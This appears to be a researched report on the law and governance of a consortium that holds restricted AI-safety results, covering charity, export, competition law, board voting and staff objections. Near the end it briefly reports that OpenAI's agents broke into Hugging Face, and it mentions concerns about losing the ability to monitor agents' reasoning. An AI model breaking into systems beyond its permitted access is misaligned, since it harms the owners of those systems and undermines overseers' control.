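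The regulation also disqualifies a scientific organisation that works only for its creators, unless the creators are themselves charities. Five developers could not found a tax-exempt research body that served them alone. An organisation also fails to qualify if it keeps control of "more than an insubstantial portion" of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research without making them available to the public. The 400 questions on biological weapons are probably subject to copyright, and a method for strengthening safeguards is arguably a process. The regulation sets no percentage, but a host that restricted most of its output could be disqualified even if its research made everyone safer.

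These conditions rest on a general rule that a charity must serve a public interest, not a private one. One of the regulation's examples is a museum that exhibits promising local artists, sells their work and gives them 90% of the price. The museum promotes art, but it benefits the artists too much to be exempt. A nonprofit that gave its best safeguards to five companies, which then sold safer products, would look rather like this museum. The resemblance would be weaker if vetted outsiders could get the same material on the same terms and the nonprofit published whatever it safely could.

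Some evaluations may also not qualify as scientific research, which does not include "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products". Designing a new test of dangerous knowledge is probably research, but running it on each new model for a fee may be ordinary testing. The tax code has a separate exempt category for testing for public safety, and the regulation gives electrical products as an example. This category has no publication requirement, but donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that qualifies only under it.

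Government work is the safest route for results that may never become public. Nonprofits such as MITRE, which runs research centres for American agencies, have done classified work for decades. A 1965 IRS ruling on a nonprofit that did social research for government agencies is a less helpful precedent, because the agencies normally cleared over 90% of the material in its reports for public release. The route also covers only work for American public bodies. A host that worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, or for several governments together, would have to qualify in another way. A nonprofit whose tax status depends on working for one government has also given up some of the independence that Bengio wanted.

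### Charity law in England and Wales

English law has no equivalent of the American route for government work, and it gives more weight to spreading knowledge. The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* says research is normally charitable only if the subject is useful, the researchers intend to pass on what they learn, and the work benefits the public. In a leading case reported in 1965, the court upheld a bequest for finding manuscripts that might show that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. The Commission wrote its guidance for universities, but the same court decisions apply to other research charities.

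The Commission takes a broad view of how a charity can share its results. If few people are likely to be interested, the charity may limit access to "persons who have sufficient reason to study the material", provided that it catalogues the material and makes its existence public. Navaie's proposal for controlled access and a public log would closely fit this description. But the Commission was writing about results of limited interest, and a host would be asking it to accept the same restrictions because results are dangerous.

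A charity can also meet the requirement by putting its results to practical use for the public, particularly if its aims go beyond education. A host that used a secret collection of jailbreaks to repair public models could meet it this way. Its founding document should therefore name the saving of lives, which English law recognises as a charitable purpose.

A charity needs a reason to delay publication. When a company sponsors the research, the Commission normally expects publication within six months of completion, and each further delay is harder to justify. Trustees have a good argument for withholding a weapons test, because public benefit has to be "balanced against any detriment or harm". They also have room for judgement, as the Commission says it would have little reason to intervene unless trustees exceeded their powers, relied on improper factors, mishandled a conflict of interest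 or made a decision that no reasonable trustees could have made.

The main obstacle for a club of developers is private benefit. A company that sees results before everyone else benefits privately, and the charity must show that this benefit is necessary, reasonable in amount and in the charity's own interests. Early access may be what the companies are paying for. If nobody publishes or applies the results, the research isn't charitable.

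| Arrangement | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Untested; the host would have to show public benefit | Plausible if the host catalogues the material and admits qualified readers |
| Delayed release | Acceptable for patents, not for a sponsor's business secrecy; untested for safety | Normally six months, longer with a good reason |
| Work for a government | Qualifies if the client is an American public body | No special treatment |
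| No release to anyone | Very doubtful, except in government work | Charitable only if the host puts the results to public use |

#### Legal forms for a British host

A British host need not be a charity. The choice depends mainly on how much of its work it expects to restrict.

| Form | Duty to spread results? | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable company limited by guarantee | Yes | Tax relief, and partners can be voting members | Must report to both Companies House and the Charity Commission |
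| Charitable incorporated organisation | Yes | Tax relief and a single regulator | Does not exist until the Commission registers it |
| Community interest company | No | A public purpose with more freedom over results | No charitable tax relief |
| Ordinary company limited by guarantee | No | Quick to set up and free to restrict | No charitable tax relief, and no regulator checks its purpose |

A community interest company has to satisfy its regulator that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. Protecting the public from misuse of AI should meet that test even if the company publishes nothing.

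Partners could also set up a charity with a separate trading company. The Charity Commission advises charities to put substantial non-charitable research into such a company, which can donate its profits to the charity. The charity could then study and publish testing methods, while the company ran restricted tests for developers. This works well if a good share of the research is publishable. If nearly all of it is secret, the charity has little to do, and it may only support the company if doing so is a prudent use of the charity's money.

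### Export law and the freedom to publish

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from open universities. President Reagan settled the resulting dispute in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, which set the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If the government needed to control federally funded fundamental research, it was to use classification rather than informal limits on who could take part or read the results.

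Export regulations now contain a similar rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of fundamental research from the main export rules if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is "fundamental" if people in the field ordinarily publish such results and the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say that research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

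A sponsor may review a paper before publication to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information, or ask for a short delay to protect a patent. But the research no longer qualifies if the sponsor can use the review to decide whether it wants the results withheld, according to guidance from the University of California.

A consortium could lose this exclusion for more of its work than it expects. If all five partners promise to abide by a committee's vote, their researchers are not free to publish even a harmless result until the committee has ruled. The ordinary export rules apply until the committee clears the result, which ends the restriction and restores the exclusion. Partners can limit the problem by naming at the start which projects need review and leaving researchers free to publish the rest.

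They would probably fail if they also argued that a restriction for public safety is neither "proprietary" nor for "national security", because a note to the regulation also covers results that an institution decides to restrict, without limiting the reasons.

Under this rule, a partner in dual-use research may be able to publish a result openly without a licence, yet need one to show it to a single vetted scientist. The need for a licence was the obstacle to the American biosecurity board's plan for the H5N1 papers.

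### A foreign researcher at the secure site

Suppose a microbiologist, an Indian citizen working in Boston on a temporary visa, visits the partners' secure site there to check the 400 questions. Even if no file leaves the country, American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces rules that covered "visual inspection by foreign nationals" and spoken exchanges. The wording has changed since, but showing someone a document or discussing it can still count as an export. The rule would not apply if the microbiologist were a permanent resident or a refugee.

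When material loses the exclusion for fundamental research, the partners have to check whether it is on the Commerce Department's control list, but the visitor does not necessarily need a licence. Most unlisted technology needs no licence, apart from special rules for a few countries, certain people and organisations, and known weapons uses. Whether the visitor needs a licence can therefore differ from one document to the next.

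| What the visitor reads | Likely position under the main export rules |
|---|---|
| A published description of the test and its overall scores | Outside the rules |
| Unpublished figures on how often models refuse | Inside the rules, but probably unlisted, so usually no licence |
| Practical answers on producing a listed pathogen | May need a licence, because the list covers some technology for producing pathogens |
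| Details of a software attack | Possibly listed, with an exception for reporting flaws so that others can fix them |

Export rules probably do not cover an answer drawn entirely from published papers. They are more likely to cover unpublished practical advice from the experts who wrote the test. Partners should have an export specialist classify the questions before anyone visits, because a licence can take months and wilful violations can lead to prison.

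Specifically military material may fall under separate, stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These also exclude fundamental research, but the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the exclusion covers only work at accredited American universities. An independent nonprofit could not use it, even for research it intended to publish.

#### When a letter replaces the list

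The list is not a complete guide for the most capable models. In January 2025, a federal rule added a control on the weights of the most advanced ones, as GAO records. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. The government formally rescinded it in November 2026 through a new regulation concerned mainly with chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says the new regulation took effect on 19 November. The rescission presumably ended the control on weights.

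But the government had already found another way to control a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, used its Mythos or Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two legal grounds: a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5.

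Controlling a model and treating access to it as an export were both new, and the legal basis for each is open to challenge. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the first letter was not made public and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Partners cannot plan for unpublished rules, so a consortium whose work depends on one American model should know in advance which tests its foreign staff could continue on another model.

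### Britain, the European Union and China

British and EU export lists also exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The research exemption depends on the work's purpose, whereas the American one depends on whether the researchers may publish. A theoretical study could remain exempt in Britain and the EU while secret, but a practical test of weapons knowledge would probably be exempt only once it was made public.

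Even publishing research can raise export-control problems. In 2012 the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam H5N1 study, to get an export licence before sending the paper to *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because the research had a practical aim. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether publication required a licence.

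The microbiologist would face fewer export restrictions at a site in London. Britain and the EU have no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so a foreign visitor can usually read listed technology there without a licence, unless someone knows that it is meant for a weapons programme abroad. Britain vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive, though. Emailing the questions to India, or carrying them there on a laptop, would still be an export. The looser rules on visitors are a reason for an international consortium to put its reading room in Europe, although material from the United States can remain subject to American rules there.

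China proposed its own list of controlled AI technologies in October 2026. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. It would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. The American letter to Anthropic did control that kind of use.

The exemption for public technology would not cover restricted results. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one tested a model together and kept the method secret, each might need its own government's permission to send its half of the work to the other. Bucknall and colleagues ranked evaluations among the harder subjects for rival states to share, and export law adds to the difficulty. A bare warning that a model is dangerous contains much less technology, so it should be easier to send.

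### Why competition law matters to a safety consortium

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output without considering their purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but states and private companies can also sue, and a successful private plaintiff can normally recover three times its losses.

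Felstead thinks most safety collaboration, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. The legal risk grows when partners agree what to do about their findings. Suppose the five partners promise to hold back any model that scores above 60% on the 400-question test. That is an agreement to limit output, and a court might rule it illegal without considering why they made it. Felstead applies the law to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023.

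| Why a developer pauses | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| It has a contract with its competitors | Considerable |
| A shared auditor reports that its own or a competitor's model has failed | Still real, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires it | None |

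The safest course is for partners to share the test results and let each developer decide alone how to respond. This has a significant drawback, because a developer may be willing to delay a model only if it knows that its competitors will do the same.

Sharing information can raise competition concerns even if the companies promise each other nothing. A company that tests a competitor's unreleased model may learn roughly when the model will go on sale and what it will do. A nonprofit host could instead run the tests itself and pass on only the safety findings. Partners who divide up research topics to save money also need to avoid dividing up customers. Felstead's example is two developers who agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers.

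Restricting results to members creates a further risk under competition law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative could expel a member without automatically breaking the law. The court said the answer might differ if the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. A consortium of the leading developers could be in that position if customers began to insist on a safety test that only its members could take. Publishing its admission criteria and giving reasons for each refusal would make the consortium's decisions easier to defend.

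#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress reduced some of these risks in 1984 with a law on joint research, which it extended to production in 1993. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the FTC limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. If a court found that a venture had cost a competitor $20 million, the partners would owe $20 million instead of $60 million. The partners may also recover their legal fees if they win.

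The Act suits restricted research better than charity or export law does. It covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, and lets partners run a venture "on a protected and proprietary basis". They can therefore keep the 400 questions secret without losing the Act's protection, but once they notify the government of the venture, it publishes their names and the project's general aims.

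The protection does not cover exchanges of information about prices, sales or costs unless the research reasonably requires them. It also excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict how members sell their products. A joint pause would probably fall outside it too. Felstead also notes that the guarantee of the rule of reason applies to people making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation between two safety teams may not qualify. A short written agreement would solve that problem.

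#### The missing American guidelines

From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered partners with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered research where at least three independent efforts could compete with the joint one. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead was still calling for a replacement in 2025.

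The withdrawal left companies without a public account of how officials would assess their case, but it did not change the statutes or make any collaboration illegal. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation earlier in 2024. The old safety zones would not have helped a consortium of most frontier developers, because it would have too large a market share and too few outside competitors.

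#### The EU research exemption

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many joint research projects until 2035. Felstead quotes the regulation's rationale that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined share of the relevant market is 25% or less. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that limit, depending on how officials defined the market.

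A second obstacle for a restricted programme is that the regulation generally requires every partner to have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. A consortium of five partners that gave the answers to a weapons test only to the two who needed them would not meet this requirement. Giving the answers to all five would meet it but increase the risk of a leak.

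A project that falls outside the exemption can still be legal, but the partners would have to show for themselves that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that each restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains. The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep the list of readers short, but not to deny a partner a harmless method that would improve its products.

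### Should Congress make an exception for AI safety?

Felstead is mainly concerned with uncertainty. Even if a court would approve a project, a company may avoid it because an investigation would cost money and damage the company's reputation. Felstead therefore suggests several changes, which differ in how much certainty they would give.

Congress could amend the 1984 Act to protect joint pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. It could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would similarly protect the exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Under the bill, officials could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.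 Such a law would give companies the most certainty, but it could lapse, as the 2015 Act did at the end of September 2025. Congress revived that Act only temporarily that November.

New guidelines would be quicker because officials could write them without Congress. Officials could include an express safe harbour for AI safety research or promise to apply the rule of reason. But guidelines do not stop private companies from suing, and a new administration can withdraw them, as the events of 2024 showed.

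There are good reasons to be wary of a broad exception. By Felstead's own account, most of the useful work is probably legal already, so the benefit depends on how many projects have been prevented only by fear of breaking the law, which nobody has measured. A broad exception could also seriously harm competition in an industry with few leading firms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already cooperate to stop others copying their models, because copying threatens their profits as well as safety. If "frontier model risk" covered that work, the exception could protect a commercial alliance.

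Competitors who cooperate on technology can break competition law if they agree to hold back improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the new equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers who adopt a common safeguard could likewise agree, openly or tacitly, not to spend money on a better one.

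This history supports a narrow exception for urgent warnings about flaws and dangerous capabilities, rather than a general one for anything companies call safety. It also supports letting each partner exceed the common standard and publish its own improvements, subject to the rules on dangerous results.

Without waiting for any of these changes, partners can send the Justice Department a description of a planned project and ask for a business review. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that fear of the last answer has discouraged AI developers from asking. Even after a favourable reply, private plaintiffs could still sue and the department could change its mind, but the procedure has worked for similar cooperation. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry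 research body, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. A good first request would cover only building and running the 400-question test, with no promise about what developers will do with the scores.

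## How can the organisation be kept to its purpose?

A business review covers the project as the partners describe it when they apply. Ten years later, the host may have a new director, a new main funder and members who want something else from it. Its work can then move away from its purpose without anyone voting for the change.

### Three ways control can drift

The largest funder can gain control just because it could withdraw its support. If one developer supplies 60% of a host's computing power, the host's managers will hesitate to propose a study that might embarrass it, even if the developer never complains. A funder can also bargain for rights to the results. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its investor Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, as Fortune (2025) reports. The rights last until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence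 (AGI) exists, whichever comes first. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Such terms may be normal between a company and an investor, but a nonprofit that accepted them would give one partner a lasting claim on its restricted results.

Member companies can also gain control together, even if no single company dominates. They all benefit from tests that their models pass and from silence about weaknesses they share.

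A government might fund a collection of jailbreaks to protect the public, then ask to use it for spying. Bengio wanted several governments to negotiate funding together so that none could redirect the work alone. That limits what each can demand as a funder, but a host must still obey the laws of the country where it keeps its material.

Secrecy makes all three kinds of drift harder to see. Outsiders can often tell when an ordinary institute has begun to favour a sponsor, because its published papers change, but they see much less of a restricted programme's work. If one partner received 30 of the year's 40 results a month before the others, the public log that Navaie proposes would not reveal it. The host could publish yearly figures on staff time by subject, who received results first, and how many requests from partners and governments it refused. These figures would be of little use to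 an attacker.

### A board with seven seats

Suppose the five partners fill three seats on the host's board and people independent of them fill the other four. The founding document requires four votes for ordinary decisions and five for a few important ones.

| Votes needed | Can the three partner directors pass a proposal? | Can they block one? | Can the four independents pass one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
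| 4 of 7 | With one independent | With one independent | Yes |
| 5 of 7 | With two independents | Yes, if they vote together | No, they need one partner |

The five-vote rule gives the partners a veto, so it suits decisions where a veto leaves things as they were, such as changing the host's purpose, selling its results or closing it down. It is a bad rule for disciplining a partner that has misused a result, because the partner directors could protect one another. The board should need only four votes for that, and for the budget, the research plan and the choice of auditors. The review committee would still decide whether to release a particular result.

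Board decisions should require a majority of all seven seats. If a majority of those present were enough and two independents missed a meeting, the three partner directors could outvote the two remaining independents.

An independent majority is a weak check on the partners if the partners choose its members. Suppose the partners propose something that all four independents privately oppose, but each independent has some chance of voting for it because the partners decide who serves another term. The next table shows how often the proposal would pass if each independent decided separately.

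| Rule | Each gives way 20% of the time | Each gives way 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 votes | 59% | 94% |
| 5 of 7 votes | 18% | 69% |
| 5 of 7 votes, including three independents | 3% | 31% |

The last rule best protects the host's purpose, but even that fails nearly a third of the time if the independents are weak enough. Changing who appoints them would do more than raising the number of votes. Neither the partners nor the full board, where partners also vote, should appoint them. A science academy, a university, a public health body and a consumer group could each appoint one independent director for a single six-year term. If one outside body or government appointed all four, control could shift to it. Only the other independents should be able to remove one, and only for misconduct.

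Independents could also choose their own successors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the company's board. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. This keeps investors out of the choice, but a group that chooses its own members may come to consist of people who agree with one another, and the consultation gives the company some influence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's public share sale to put increasing pressure on the arrangement.

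### The Frontier Model Forum: the funders govern

The Frontier Model Forum has no independent majority on its board. According to its *Our mission*, representatives of its member companies oversee it, and the companies' fees pay for it. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers business associations, rather than a charity under section 501(c)(3). Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member, four of whom worked in policy or public affairs.

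The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which the website Siviq republishes, counts four of the five voting directors as independent, even though each voting member could appoint one director. On the American tax form, independence depends mainly on whether a director receives money from the nonprofit itself, so an executive from a member company can qualify. The fifth director was presumably the Forum's own salaried head. A consortium needs a stricter definition that excludes anyone who has recently worked for a partner, owns shares in one or depends on one for grants.

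The Frontier Model Forum promised a global advisory board with members from universities and civil society on its 2024 web page, *Our mission*. The current page does not mention one. The Forum has also taken over the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants funded by companies and philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which its member companies govern, now manages grants to researchers who may find fault with those companies' models. There is no public evidence that the companies have steered the grants, but there is no longer an outside manager to make that difficult.

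This structure suits some of the Forum's work. Companies may share a jailbreak more readily with an organisation they control, and the Forum openly calls itself "industry-supported". But it would be a poor structure for judging the Forum's own members or holding results on the public's behalf.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could have the same weakness. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, relaying The Information, reports that the body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would set the qualifications for independent auditors, including those who assess its founders. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to seek agreement within the industry before involving the government.

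### Rules for the partners

Equal votes stop the largest contributor from gaining a majority by contributing more, but it can still threaten to withdraw its computers, and companies with separate votes may have common interests. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic held the three partner seats in the example, one group of connected companies would control the whole veto. A limit on votes should treat companies with large stakes in one another as a single partner.

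Conflict-of-interest rules usually require directors to declare a personal interest and stay out of the vote. According to its tax return, the Forum has directors sign a yearly statement, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. Such rules work when a director owns shares in a supplier, but work badly when the conflict comes from holding a partner's seat on the board. If the board must decide whether to report a flaw in every partner's model, all three partner directors have a conflict. If all three stepped aside, the four independent directors could still act under the four-vote rule, but only unanimously. The board could not act under the five-vote rule, so the founding document should lower the number of votes required when directors withdraw.

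A ban on selling results or licensing them exclusively stops one partner from making shared safety work its private property. But a partner may still get much the same advantage by seeing a method six months early or hiring the team that developed it. A non-exclusive licence can also be exclusive in practice if only one partner has enough computing power to use the method. The ban should cover early access, and should still apply if the host merges with another organisation or runs out of money.

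Partners that leave take knowledge with them. They should return or delete restricted files, remain bound by the limits on use, and let the host keep using whatever they contributed, although nobody can fully verify the deletion or make former staff forget what they learned. Partners can also gain power by threatening to leave, which a long notice period would reduce. The Frontier Model Forum asks companies to commit to at least three years of financial support (*Membership*). A consortium could also require a year's notice, and end a partner's access to new results on the day the partner gives notice.

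### Mission locks, and what happened at OpenAI

A mission lock is a legal provision that makes an organisation's purpose hard or impossible to change. The simplest kind requires an outside party to consent to any change. An English charitable company, for example, needs the Charity Commission's approval to change its charitable purposes. A lock can be too restrictive, however. If ARIA had written its first technical plan into a nonprofit's founding document, the organisation might have had to continue research that its funder no longer thought useful. Partners should lock the purpose, such as protecting the public from misuse of AI, but not the research agenda.

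OpenAI is the best-known test of such a lock. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. Under the proposal, the business would be run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and the nonprofit would work on health care, education and science.

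Charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work. But by then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

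Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former employee, compares the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole enterprise | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can halt a release |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
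| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, and a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

#### What the attorneys general required

In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the attorney general agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if its risks fall within the company's thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, the nonprofit must also have at least two directors,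 including the committee's chair, who serve only the nonprofit.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a yearly public report, regular meetings with state officials and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or give up control. The notice gives officials time to go to court, but the agreement gives them no veto. The nonprofit's powers depend on a special class of shares, and its own board can surrender them. The company's board also judges whether its own directors are independent.

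#### How supporters and critics read it

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the commitments put safety first and would let the nonprofit pursue its mission "far into the future". Senator Chris Coons welcomed a deal that kept a nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

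Not For Private Gain described the result as much better than the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main concern was that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. It also noted that the nonprofit's right to extra shares rewards fast growth, which might influence a decision to delay a model. A document that OpenAI has not published defines some of the safety committee's powers.

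Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit's 26% stake makes this difficult. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. But its protection will weaken if the company issues new shares that dilute its stake.

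OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business but could not use it, because the organisation depended on staff and investors who sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Although this overlooks the dismissal, Altman's return supports Weissman's conclusion.

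Enforcing the purpose in court also proved difficult. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that the limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years and that Musk planned to appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Donors to a restricted programme would find it even harder to sue in time, because they might not see the evidence for years. A court may accept a late claim if nobody could have discovered the breach earlier, but partners should not rely on this. They could give an outside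 body a contractual right to inspect the host every year.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left its stated mission unchanged but reduced the nonprofit's control over the business. Officials with the power to object preserved more of that control than the nonprofit's directors had proposed to keep. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by their verifiable behaviour.

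A consortium can avoid some of OpenAI's difficulties by having no shareholders and no commercial subsidiary. It would still depend on its partners' staff and computers, so its independent directors need a plan for running the host if the largest partner leaves.

### When staff object

Employees may be the only people outside management who can see a restricted programme drifting from its purpose. They are also bound to secrecy, so objections and leaks can be hard to tell apart, which lets an organisation present an objection as a leak.

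In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did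 not publicly explain what else had happened.

The researchers deny this account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI complained he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he never shared the company's intellectual property. Both believed the company wanted to punish them for their safety work. Korbak had spent months warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

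The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to support open discussion with researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The blogger thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of earlier dismissals. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Those earlier dismissals are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show what happened in 2026. OpenAI may also have had legal reasons to withhold details. A written rule on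 what Korbak could tell METR, and a record of what he did tell it, would have given an independent reviewer something to check.

#### What a confidentiality agreement should permit

A confidentiality agreement should name people whom employees can tell about wrongdoing, and who can both act on a concern and keep the secret. If the agreement banned all disclosure, an employee who saw wrongdoing could only stay silent or leak. If it let employees tell anyone they thought should know, it would bring back the unilateralist's curse, since the least cautious employee could release a dangerous result.

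| Who may hear the concern | What staff may disclose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The independent directors | Anything, including restricted results | No manager's permission needed |
| Regulators | Evidence of danger or lawbreaking, with any restricted material they need | A secure contact agreed in advance |
| Named evaluators | Anything within the written scope of their assessment | The evaluator follows the host's storage rules, and both sides keep a record |
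| The employee's lawyer | Whatever the advice requires | Hazardous technical details removed |
| Everyone else | That the employee objects, and why in general terms | No restricted content |

The first channel should lead to the independent directors rather than the full board, because a complaint may concern a partner with a seat on the board. The other channels are needed in case the independent directors ignore a complaint. An employee who thinks the partners are misusing the 400-question test could report this to a regulator without sending any of the questions, and most complaints about conduct could likewise be made without sharing restricted material.

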